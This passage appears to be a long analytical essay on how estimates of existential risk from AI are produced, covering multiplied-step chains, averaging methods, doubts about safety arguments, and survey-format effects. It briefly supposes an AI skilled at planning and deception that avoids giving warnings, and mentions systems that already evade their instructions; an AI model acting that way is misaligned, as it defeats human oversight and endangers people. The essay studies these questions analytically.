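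But numbers can make a disagreement clearer than words can. The sceptics and the concerned group of 2023 were far apart on the risk by 2100, but they gave similar estimates, 30 and 40 percent respectively, for a wider set of bad outcomes over a thousand years. Much of their apparent dispute about whether AI is dangerous was about timing, which the words "high" and "low" would have concealed. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Karger, said that when people call the risk high, she can't tell whether they mean 2 percent or 40 percent.

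Narayanan and Kapoor answer that numbers don't prevent such confusion. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have experts state their fears in plain words. Yet people could see how odd Khan's optimism was only because she gave the number. Hegemon's *We're all going to die?*, by a political scientist, suggests the reasonable compromise that a percentage is fine as long as everyone understands it as a person's confidence and doesn't treat it like the odds of a lottery. Karger's defence works well for numbers used this way, but it gives much less support to putting the median into a cost-benefit calculation.

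A second reply is that a government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to choose, because allowing companies to release ever more capable systems is also a decision. Another reader asked Narayanan and Kapoor how they could call the forecasts unreliable and still be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary. A government that turns down the $100 billion measure seems to be acting as if the risk were below 0.125 percent.

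But the government may have other reasons, such as doubting that the measure would work or believing it has no right to impose it. Nobody can infer a probability from a government's decision without knowing what else it cares about. The reply is right that the government must still choose, but it would be a mistake to conclude that every choice contains an unstated estimate.

The harder problem for Narayanan and Kapoor is that they ask people who want restrictions to justify them, but treat unrestricted development as needing no such defence. Véliz observes that most of the risk falls on people who don't make the decisions, and compares AI companies to the bankers of 2008. If the state shouldn't restrict people on grounds they can reasonably reject, people might also object to companies endangering them on such grounds. The principle alone doesn't determine who should have to prove their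 case.

Politicians can also use the lack of reliable numbers as a reason to wait. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes Narayanan and Kapoor alongside members of Congress from California who opposed a state AI safety bill because there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties. Narayanan and Kapoor don't recommend waiting for such evidence, and acknowledge that it may come too late. Unlike those politicians, the mathematician Timothy Gowers took his uncertainty as a reason to act. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), he explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he didn't know how worried to be and the stakes were too high to leave the question unresolved.

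### What Narayanan and Kapoor would do instead

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which AI turns on humanity, "speculative". They mean that the true risk could be zero and that research might show it. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and further measurements settled the matter. Nuclear war is different, because no amount of observation will reveal that the risk was zero all along. This is a good argument for research but not against estimates, since the astronomers' 2 percent was useful before anyone knew the answer.

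They recommend policies that help across a wide range of possible risks. They want governments to fund research on how people misuse AI, require companies to report accidents, protect whistleblowers and build early warning systems. Governments should also help society absorb shocks, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power companies find weaknesses in their software. They still support forecasting AI's progress and its economic effects, where forecasters can build a track record.

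*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) sets a higher bar for policies that act before any harm has occurred, restrict people who aren't directly responsible for it, or bypass the normal lawmaking process. Kapoor and Narayanan expect limits on access to powerful AI to gain only a few months, because freely available models catch up quickly. But they admit that the US government has been bad at the patient work they prefer.

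They republished their 2024 essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, after Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent. They wrote that the new estimates were no more rigorous than the old ones, but stressed that they favour numerical forecasts in general. Narayanan advises the LEAP panel.

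Their tone about the danger itself varies. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan includes existential threats among valid worries. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, he and Kapoor agree that governments spend far too little on preparing for catastrophes, but they call warnings of extinction wrong and counterproductive, though sincere. Calling the warnings wrong is a stronger claim than calling the estimates unreliable, so it needs support from their other arguments, such as the one about slow adoption.

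One of their recommendations also depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Most of the policies they propose would help in any future, but they want governments to encourage competition and the open release of AI models, cautiously and while staying ready to change course. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Whether less concentrated power is worth that risk depends on how likely such a system is to be dangerous, even if nobody states the probability.

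## How multiplied steps, uncertain inputs and faulty arguments change the number

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust estimates of AI risk because each rests on somebody's judgment. Even people with nearly the same judgments can end up on opposite sides of one percent, because their totals also depend on how many steps they divide an argument into, how they average answers they are unsure of, and whether they allow for the chance that the whole argument is mistaken.

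### Long chains and small products

In August 2015 Nate Silver, an American election forecaster, gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass, from the early campaign to the party convention, and gave him at best even odds at each. Multiplying six halves gives about 1.6 percent. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's odds implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, gave Trump 75 percent.

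Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on a website that explains mathematics and reasoning, uses this case to describe a general error, in which someone lists many stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability and multiplies them to get a small number. This method can make almost any claim look improbable, including claims that turn out to be true. The entry quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author with Nate Soares of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calling the approach "a doomed methodology". Rob Bensinger suspected that this error explained much of the gap between his own estimate and the 5 percent that Joe Carlsmith got from six premises.

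The multiplication itself is correct. The probability that A, B and C all happen is

P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

Mistakes come from the probabilities people assign to each stage. For each later stage, a forecaster has to imagine that all the earlier ones have happened and ask what else would probably be true. If Trump had won the early primaries, for example, he was clearly a stronger candidate than he had seemed in August. Silver knew this rule, but Arbital suggests that imagining a surprise changes people's minds much less than seeing one. To come close to the markets' estimate, Silver would have had to give Trump about 80 percent at one of the last two stages and 90 percent at the other, which would have looked overconfident at the time.

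People also tend to choose probabilities near the middle of the scale. If they do this at every step, the length of the list determines the total:

| Number of steps | 50% at each step | 60% at each step | 75% at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.3% | 13% | 32% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 4.7% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 5.6% |

The number of steps in the list shouldn't change the final probability. If someone splits a 60 percent step into two equally likely parts, each part should get about 77 percent, so that their product is still about 60 percent. A forecaster who instead answers 60 percent for every step will get a final probability below one percent by the tenth step, whatever the subject.

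A chain can also leave out other ways to reach the same outcome. Silver's sixth stage was a convention fight, which never took place because Trump won enough delegates in the fifth. In Carlsmith's chain, companies need strong incentives to build dangerous AI, but someone might build it out of curiosity. Carlsmith considered such cases but doubted they made up more than about half of the risk. If he is right, including them would at most about double his 5 percent. Doubling Ben Garfinkel's 0.4 percent would still leave it below one percent.

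Silver's forecast is only one case, and people remember it because Trump won but forget the candidates whom the same method correctly dismissed. Arbital concedes that a low figure may have been reasonable in August 2015. The gap between 25 and 75 percent in March is better evidence against Silver's method, because it shows that his probabilities for the later steps were too low given that the earlier ones had happened. For the same reason, a forecaster who raises her estimate that powerful AI will arrive by 2070 should also reconsider her probabilities for the later steps.

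Dividing a question into steps also has advantages. A detailed story often feels more likely than a vague one, though every added detail can only make it less likely. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. "A cult uses AI to design a virus that kills a billion people" may sound more plausible than "AI causes a billion deaths", but the second includes the first. Writing down each step makes a forecaster notice how much has to happen for the story to come true. People may also fail to multiply the probabilities at all. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (van Gelder, 2016) connects this error with Yudkowsky's point. Ten independent steps that each have a 90 percent chance will all succeed only 35 percent of the time, which is lower than many people would guess.

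*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that lists of alternative routes can mislead in the other direction. Ten independent routes to catastrophe, each given a modest-looking 5 percent chance, add up to a total risk of 40 percent. At 0.05 percent each, the total is 0.5 percent. Few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between a 5 percent chance and a 0.05 percent chance. A worried writer can also always raise the total by adding another route, just as a sceptical one can lower an estimate by adding another step.

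### When people see the odds of each route

The way a writer lists the routes to an outcome can change how likely it seems, even when the total probability stays the same. In *The Unlikelihood Effect*, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) told 390 online workers that everyone had a 58 percent chance of catching an invented infection from flea bites. One group read that a single kind of flea carried it, and a second read the names of seven kinds. A third read the same seven names, each with its own probability, such as 8 percent, adding up to 58 percent. Participants then marked how likely the infection was on an unnumbered scale, and the researchers converted each mark to a score from 0 to 100.

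| What participants read besides the 58 percent total | Average score |
|---|---|
| One kind of flea | 56.2 |
| Seven kinds of flea | 61.1 |
| Seven kinds of flea, each with its probability | 47.9 |

Naming more causes made the infection seem more likely, as earlier research would predict. Giving the probability of each cause as well made it seem much less likely, although all three groups had read the same total probability.

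The effect appeared even when the second cause added almost nothing to the total probability. In another experiment, some participants read that a medicine gave 70 percent of people a headache through one protein. Others also read that a further 0.001 percent got one through a different protein, for a total of 70.001 percent. The second group read about a slightly higher risk but rated it lower, at 6.9 out of 10 instead of 7.5. The effect also held for good outcomes, so wishful thinking can't explain it. Karmarkar and Kupor think that small probabilities make people consider why something might not happen, and that people then come closer to averaging their impressions than to adding them.

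If this carries over to AI, saying that it could cause extinction through disease, nuclear war or a poisoned atmosphere will make the danger feel larger, but giving those routes probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 percent may make it feel smaller than their total of 0.6 percent. However, these experiments used totals between 58 and 86 percent, and participants didn't have to produce a probability from scratch. The experiments also tested alternative routes, any one of which was enough, whereas Carlsmith's premises all have to be true. The results are a reason to be careful about how a breakdown affects readers, but they can't show that Carlsmith's breakdown made his own estimate too low.

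### Averaging over uncertain steps

Forecasters are rarely sure of the probability they give each step. Alex Bates, a health economist, examined how this uncertainty affects the overall probability in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a charitable fund's competition for essays that might change its mind about AI. Bates asked 42 people, mostly readers of forums where AI risk is a common topic, to estimate the probabilities of six steps similar to Carlsmith's. Bates told them to assume that someone invents human-level AI, and to consider only catastrophes in which it gets out of control.

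The typical answers ranged from 57 percent, for the step in which AI permanently disempowers humanity, to 97 percent, for strong incentives to build it. The product of the six answers was 18.7 percent. When Bates asked the same people for the overall risk directly, the typical answer was 23.2 percent. Dividing the question into six steps lowered the total only slightly, which is some evidence that long chains of steps don't always produce tiny numbers.

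Bates then had a computer pick one person's answer to each of the six questions at random, multiply the answers together, and repeat this 5,000 times. Slightly more than half of the results were below 3 percent, and about 5 percent were 50 percent or higher. The essay's headline figure of 1.6 percent was a geometric mean of the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). The ordinary mean of the same results was 9.65 percent.

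Many results were low because high and low answers don't cancel out when they are multiplied. If five steps multiply to 8 percent, a sixth step of 10 percent lowers the total to 0.8 percent, but a sixth step of 100 percent leaves it at 8 percent.

A simpler example makes the pattern easier to see. Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, and a forecaster thinks each one is equally likely to have a probability of 0.1 or 0.9. Suppose also that learning the probability of one step would tell her nothing about the others. There are 64 equally likely combinations:

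| Steps with probability 0.9 | Combinations | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 53% |
| 5 | 6 | 5.9% |
| 4 | 15 | 0.66% |
| 3 | 20 | 0.073% |
| 2 or fewer | 22 | Below 0.01% |

The median is about 0.07 percent, and 57 of the 64 combinations are below one percent. But the mean is 1.6 percent, the same as multiplying six steps of 0.5. More than half of that mean comes from the single worst combination. (It matches Bates's headline figure only by coincidence, since that was a different kind of average.)

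For a bet, the forecaster should use the mean. Suppose a bookmaker sells 64,000 tickets, each paying $1,000 if a different danger of this kind comes true. Priced at the median risk, the tickets would sell for 73 cents each and bring in about $47,000. But on average 1,000 of the dangers would come true, and the bookmaker would owe $1 million. The fair price is therefore $15.63 a ticket, even though most tickets are worth far less.

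Readers raised this objection in the comments under Bates's essay. One proposed a game that a player wins if two coins both come up heads. The first coin is fair. The second comes up heads either 2 or 98 percent of the time, and the player doesn't know which. Her chance of winning is either 1 or 49 percent, which averages 25 percent. If she gains $80 for winning and loses $20 for losing, she makes $5 a game on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives her only about a 9 percent chance, so a player who relied on it would turn down a good bet.

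The method came from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why nobody has found aliens. Bates explains it with an example from the blogger Scott Alexander. If God tosses a coin and makes either ten billion alien civilisations or none, the average is five billion, but finding none would be no surprise. The method works there because the puzzle is about how many civilisations there are. With AI, the uncertain quantity is itself a probability. If God tosses a coin to decide whether the risk is 3 or 33 percent, the risk for anyone who hasn't seen the coin is 18 percent, the average of the two.

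Bates accepted that the choice of average was open to argument, but thought the spread of results mattered more than any single number. The reply compares AI to a house with a 10 percent chance of catching fire each year. A builder then tells the owner that a bad electrician wired some of the houses in the area, and that those have a 50 percent chance of fire while the rest have 1 percent. The owner should find out who did the wiring before paying for expensive insurance. The comparison gives a strong reason to research whether AI is very dangerous or hardly dangerous at all. Until that is known, though, the average risk still sets a fair price for the insurance.

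### Steps that rise and fall together

Another reader objected that people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the others. Drawing each answer from a different person removes that correlation. In the example with 64 combinations, suppose all six steps share one cause, so their probabilities are either all 0.1 or all 0.9. The mean rises from 1.6 to 26.6 percent, even though the forecaster's answer to each separate question is still 50 percent.

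This is also how someone can make Silver's mistake without any error in multiplication. If the first step happens, the forecaster should suspect that she is in the dangerous world, and should raise her estimate for the second step to 82 percent. By the fourth step it should be about 90 percent. The correct chain is roughly

0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.27.

A forecaster who leaves every step at 50 percent gets a total 17 times too low.

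The survey answers were less closely linked than that, but the links still changed the result. When Bates multiplied each person's own six answers and then averaged the products, the ordinary mean was about 17.3 percent, compared with 9.65 percent when answers from different people were mixed. Using each person's own answers also raised the geometric figure from 1.6 to 2.3 percent. Extreme answers had a larger effect on the geometric figure, which rose to about 7 percent after Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question.

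Almost everyone in the survey thought the risk was above 1.6 percent, so Bates's headline is a poor summary of their beliefs and an even worse guide to what they should bet. The 17.3 percent isn't reliable evidence of the true risk either, because the respondents came from communities that already worry about AI.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A forecaster can be uncertain about more than her inputs, because the argument that connects them may be faulty. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when experts calculate a tiny risk, the result holds only if their argument is sound. The formula for the overall risk is

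P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A),

where X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a careful report puts a risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. Multiplying those two gives one in a million, so her overall estimate should be about a thousand times the report's. If the catastrophe happened, a flaw in the report would be a far better explanation than extraordinary bad luck.

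Now suppose a sceptic has an argument that AI poses almost no risk, and gives it a 5 percent chance of being flawed. Her total depends on how dangerous she thinks AI would be in that case:

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% |
| 2% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 1% |
| 50% | 2.5% |

The risk if the argument fails is the hardest part to estimate. A mistake in an argument for safety removes a reason for confidence but doesn't show that anything is dangerous, so the sceptic should go back to whatever she would have believed without the argument. Two people who agree about the argument and its chance of being wrong could still reach 0.1 and 1 percent because their estimates without it were different.

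David Thorstad's estimate of 1 in 5 million shows how much doubt about an argument can matter. Someone who thought his reasoning had a 5 percent chance of being badly wrong, and who would accept Carlsmith's 5 percent if it were, should put the risk at 0.25 percent. That is 12,500 times Thorstad's estimate but still well below one percent. To reach one percent, they would need to give his reasoning a 20 percent chance of failure. Such doubt is therefore a much stronger objection to estimates near one in a million than to estimates of a few tenths of a percent.

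The correction is meant for a number that comes from a particular argument, and applying it to an overall judgment can count the same doubt twice. A superforecaster who gives 0.4 percent after considering everything, including her own fallibility, has already allowed for the chance that her reasoning is wrong. The formula also lowers very high estimates. Someone whose argument implies a 99 percent risk, but who sees a 5 percent chance that the argument is flawed and would put the risk at 2 percent if it were, should lower her total to about 94 percent.

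Ord and colleagues judge how often arguments fail by looking at error rates in other fields. One analysis of medical papers estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal checked as closely as the best ones do. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the times they give a drug, even though lives depend on it. These figures are only a rough guide, since many flawed papers are never retracted and physicists may be more careful with arithmetic than busy hospital staff are.

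Ord and colleagues distinguish between mistakes in the calculation, the model and the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation mistake, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because the theory he relied on was incomplete, as nobody yet knew about the heat from radioactivity.

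The arithmetic in estimates of AI risk is easy to check. Errors are more likely in the model, such as in the choice of premises or the theory of how capable systems will behave. Nobody can look up a failure rate for such arguments. They have been tested less than published calculations in medicine or physics, so 5 percent seems a low guess for the chance that one contains a serious mistake.

### What happened with particle colliders

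Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, some people worried that its collisions might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. An influential 1999 analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year.

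The analysis needed about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would add up to a 0.3 percent chance of a mistake somewhere. That is 1.5 million times the risk calculated in the analysis.

The safety case turned out to have a flaw. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the physicists had ignored the anthropic shadow, which made the Earth's survival weaker evidence than they had assumed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year.

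Ord and colleagues use this case to show that experts can overlook an important flaw in a safety argument. The case also shows that fixing a flaw doesn't necessarily reveal a greater danger, since the corrected limit was 2,000 times lower than the original.

Some people feared that the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva, would create dangerous black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability of disaster below 1 in 10⁴⁰. The paper argues that the chance that such a low estimate is wrong is much greater than the chance of disaster it gives.

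Mangano's written analysis with Steven Giddings was more convincing, because it gave no probability and relied on several layers of argument. Several theories predict that such black holes would evaporate at once. Any that survived could be dangerous only if they also shed their electric charge, which current physics makes unlikely. If both of those arguments failed, cosmic rays should already have made black holes that destroy dense stars, but astronomers still observe such stars. The Earth would be in danger only if all three arguments were wrong. Ord and colleagues still thought the stakes were high enough to justify further review.

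Sceptics of AI risk also have several arguments, including that killing everyone is difficult, that there would probably be early warnings and that people adopt new technology slowly. If each of these three had a 20 percent chance of failing, independently of the others, all three would fail only 0.8 percent of the time. But they could all fail for the same reason. An AI much better at planning and deception than sceptics expect might find new ways to kill, avoid giving any warning and persuade people to adopt it quickly. The more the arguments depend on a shared assumption about what AI can do, the less each additional one reduces the chance that they are all wrong.

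### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman found similar overconfidence at NASA after the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

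Feynman compared these figures with the record of other solid-fuel rockets, 121 of which had failed in nearly 2,900 flights. After allowing for the early failures of new designs and the special care NASA took, he thought a failure rate slightly below 1 in 100 might be possible, but probably not 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that because the Shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

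Managers had also misread a warning. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, in one case to a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test. Managers called this a safety factor of three. But the designers had never intended the seals to erode, so any erosion showed that something was happening that NASA didn't understand.

By 2004 NASA had lost two Shuttles in 113 flights, according to Space.com's *NASA Works to Lower Shuttle, ISS Flight Risk*. If each flight had carried the 1 in 100 risk of loss that the engineers estimated, the chance of at least two losses would have been about 31 percent. At the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, it would have been less than one in a million.

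Even the engineers may have been too optimistic about the early flights. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used three decades of experience to estimate the risk at different times. He put the chance of losing the crew and vehicle on the first flight at 1 in 12 (cited in Orr, 2015). He found that the risk barely improved over the first 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with its main causes, and that it fell substantially only after disasters made those causes obvious. This gives some support to people who expect accidents to make AI safer, although NASA kept flying despite the early warning from the eroded seals.

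The comparison with AI is limited because Feynman could consult thousands of launches of similar rockets, while no comparable record exists for AI that might escape human control. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the two cases differ only in degree, because the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials and also had to rely on judgment. The managers' mistake shows that an organisation can sincerely believe a figure a thousand times too low, but not that everyone who gives a low figure for AI is making the same mistake.

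### Dropped pencils and other wild claims

Allowing for a small chance of error can raise a risk estimate from one in a billion to one in a million, but Ord and colleagues argue that this doesn't make every wild claim worth worrying about. For example, nobody can prove beyond all doubt that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Since there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to do this, however, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster. The two risks cancel out, so there is no reason to act either way.

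That reply deals with what to do about the pencil, but the objection is also about probability. Under the formula, the risk can still be small if an argument fails. Suppose someone is 99.9 percent sure of her reasons for thinking that pencils are harmless. If those reasons were wrong, she would still have no evidence that pencils destroy planets, so the second part of the formula would remain extremely small.

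The probabilities of competing wild claims also can't total more than 100 percent, as one reader noted when discussing Thorstad's low figure. If 1,000 stories each describe a different first cause of human extinction, their probabilities can average at most 0.1 percent.

Ord and colleagues also apply the method to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and that readers should accept a report's figure of one in a billion. A 10 percent chance that the correct figure is one in a million still brings the average to about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure. They accept that some tiny probabilities are reliable, such as those in lotteries. But lottery organisers know exactly how their lottery works, while nobody knows exactly how future AI will work.

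A related objection is called Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and threatens an enormous harm. If the harm is large enough, even a minute chance that the stranger is telling the truth seems to justify paying. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that this has little to do with AI, because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Most published estimates fit that description, but the argument can't persuade someone who accepts Thorstad's figure of 1 in 5 million.

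AI differs from the pencil because people can describe how it might cause a catastrophe, some of today's systems already evade their instructions, and many specialists are worried. Those are reasons to think the risk would not be negligible if a sceptic's main argument failed, but they don't determine whether it would be 2 percent or 20 percent. If the argument has a 5 percent chance of failing, the overall risk would be 0.1 percent in the first case and 1 percent in the second.

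## How the wording of the question changes the answer

The way someone asks a forecaster for a probability can change her answer more than months of debate. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Ezra Karger said that the AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6 to 3 percent during the XPT. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, changing the form of the question lowered the median by a factor of 600,000.

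### The same graduates, asked twice

The Forecasting Research Institute put some of the tournament's questions to 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, says the graduates were largely from the UK and the US. Their median answers fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts, and Karger at first wondered what the institute had learned by asking specialists at all.

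The institute surveyed the same people again. This time it first showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then estimated each risk by filling in the X in "1 in X".

| Extinction by 2100 | Median in percentages | Median as "1 in X", with examples | First answer divided by second |
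|---|---|---|---|
| From AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |

At least half of the group put the risk from AI at 1 in 30 million or less, so a few people typing too many zeros can't explain this result.

In the second set of answers, most of the graduates put the total risk below the estimated risk from asteroids alone. Rowe and Beard's figure for asteroids, about 1 in 100,000 per century, is more than a hundred times the graduates' median for all causes together, and even the asteroid estimates that are ten times lower exceed that median. This is a reason to doubt that the second set shows what people really believe once they understand small numbers.

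Asking for percentages has its own problems. Rethink Priorities (2024) reports that in its earlier survey of Americans, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was around 15 percent, three times what the XPT's graduates gave for extinction from all causes. The most common answer was only about 1 percent. In *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, 395 Americans gave a median of 5 percent for extinction from any cause within 100 years, the same as the graduates. They also gave 1 percent for 50 years and 20 percent for 500, and were fairly confident in their answers. The 100-year and 500-year answers are quite consistent, since a constant yearly risk that came to 5 percent over one century would come to about 23 percent over five. But consistent answers can still all be far too high if everyone is using the same unsuitable scale.

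### Two changes at once

The graduates' second questionnaire differed from the first in both its format and its examples, and the institute didn't try either change alone.

| Extinction from AI by 2100 | Without examples | With examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in percentages | 2% | No data |
| Answer as "1 in X" | No data | 1 in 30 million |

Without the two missing results, nobody can tell how much of the drop came from the odds format and how much from the examples. Some of the graduates may also have reconsidered because they were answering for the second time.

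Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about the cause. One blamed the format, because people see percentages in election forecasts, where most numbers are between 5 and 95, and odds in lotteries, where the chances are tiny. To this reader, 0.1 percent felt like a low estimate of the chance of extinction, while the equivalent 1 in 1,000 felt high. Another reader suspected the examples and proposed a test. One group would answer in percentages after seeing that death by lightning has a 0.0003 percent chance. A second group would answer in odds after seeing only fairly common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or death in a car accident (1 in 100). If only the first group gave tiny answers, the examples would be responsible.

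The institute ran a follow-up in which it removed the rarest examples. Several people then chose the lowest probability left on the list. Karger thinks these people may be badly calibrated, or may just be trying to convey that they think the risk is very low.

Suppose a respondent thinks AI is about as likely to kill everyone as the least likely thing she can think of. If she has to give a percentage, she writes 1. If she sees a list that ends with a newborn becoming president, she writes 1 in 10 million, and if it ends with lightning, she writes 1 in 300,000. Her highest and lowest answers differ by a factor of 100,000, though her opinion hasn't changed. Karger doesn't say how many people answered this way, so it may explain only part of the drop.

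The answer format could matter even without examples. Many people answer in whole percentages, and the smallest one above zero is 1. Someone who thinks the risk is 1 in 1,000 must then choose between 0 percent, which seems to mean that extinction is impossible, and 1 percent, which is ten times their estimate. This may be why 1 percent was the most common answer in Rethink Priorities' survey. A "1 in X" format has no such limit, so people can easily give much smaller probabilities by adding zeros.

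Odds can also make a risk feel bigger. In the experiments in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, participants perceived the same risk as 30 percentage points higher when they read it as "1 in x" than when they read it as a percentage. Someone who feels that a risk is tiny would then have to choose a smaller probability in odds than in percentages to express that feeling, which fits the direction of the graduates' change. But the risks tested went no lower than 0.1 percent, and the difference between formats may have been shrinking by that point, so this effect alone is unlikely to explain a 600,000-fold difference.

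Ratios also don't always affect people in the same direction. *The 1-in-X Effect* describes earlier research in which people preferred a lottery with a 10 in 100 chance of winning to one with a 1 in 10 chance, apparently because they noticed the 10 more than the 100.

### Ignored until someone asks

In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute says that people usually treat very unlikely events as if they couldn't happen, but give them far too much weight when asked to think about them. The institute calls this a "Heisenberg effect", after the physicist associated with the idea that measuring something can disturb it. If this is right, many of the graduates may have had no opinion about extinction from AI until the survey prompted them to form one.

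Laboratory evidence supports a more complicated version of this account. In *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events* (2019), Szollosi, Liang and colleagues had students choose between two buttons 120 times. In the basic version, one button always took away 3 points. The other took away 20 points with a probability of 15 percent and nothing otherwise, so its average loss was also 3 points. After the first 40 rounds, the students also estimated the chance of the 20-point loss before each choice.

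Participants chose the risky button more than half the time, as if they thought the loss was rarer than it was, but when asked, they overestimated its probability. In an earlier experiment with the same design, the average estimate was about 25 percent. If the loss had been that likely, the risky button would have lost 5 points a round on average, making it clearly the worse choice.

Szollosi and colleagues argue that this behaviour is less contradictory than it looks. Most participants wrongly believed they could spot patterns in a random sequence. They took the risk when they expected no loss and avoided it when they thought a loss was due. Looking for patterns also made their estimates more erratic, and erratic estimates tend towards the middle of the scale. On a percentage scale, someone whose true figure is 0.1 percent can guess almost 100 points too high but only a tenth of a point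 too low.

When participants didn't have to choose and earned more for accurate estimates, their average came closer to 15 percent. However, a 15 percent event is 150 times as likely as a 0.1 percent one, and these students could expect to see it about 18 times. Forecasters of human extinction never see the event, and nobody can pay them later for having been right. The experiment supports the idea that the percentage scale inflates small estimates, but we can't tell from it how much the scale inflates estimates of a risk like extinction from AI.

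### A ladder of familiar risks

One possible remedy is to let people compare an unfamiliar risk with familiar ones. Doctors and officials sometimes do this with a risk ladder, which lists hazards in order of probability. In *Experimental tests of risk ladders in the elicitation of perceived likelihood*, Persoskie and Downs (2015) examined whether such comparisons also help people make their own estimates.

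In three experiments, participants estimated the likelihood of hazards on different numerical scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". The scale strongly affected the size of their estimates. Showing some participants a ladder or a set of comparison risks did not narrow the gap between the scales, or make their estimates agree better with their ratings on other kinds of scale. The comparisons did reduce gross overestimates of rare events, while changing estimates of more common ones relatively little.

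These results suggest that both changes in the XPT's survey mattered. The examples probably lowered the graduates' answers, as comparison risks did in Persoskie and Downs's study. But two groups who saw identical examples might still have disagreed widely if one wrote percentages and the other wrote odds. The experiments used hazards that occur, so researchers could tell when an estimate was too high. They can't check estimates of extinction from AI this way, so a fall from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million might correct an overestimate or might leave the answer several orders of magnitude too low.

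### Whether experts are affected too

If experts and superforecasters react as the graduates did, their medians are weak evidence about whether the risk is below one percent. In September 2024 Karger said that the institute hadn't yet asked either group the odds question.

An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity under its announcement, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected a smaller one among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. The reader who had blamed the format agreed, but pointed out that an effect much smaller than six orders of magnitude could still be large. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' median by three orders of magnitude and the AI experts' by four, the superforecasters' 0.38 percent would become about 1 in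 260,000 and the experts' 3 percent about 1 in 330,000. The experts would then be the less worried group.

The odds format could change the answer to the one percent question even if it affected the AI experts far less than it affected the graduates. The experts' median would fall below one percent if the format lowered it by slightly more than a factor of three, which is about a twelfth of the effect on the graduates in orders of magnitude.

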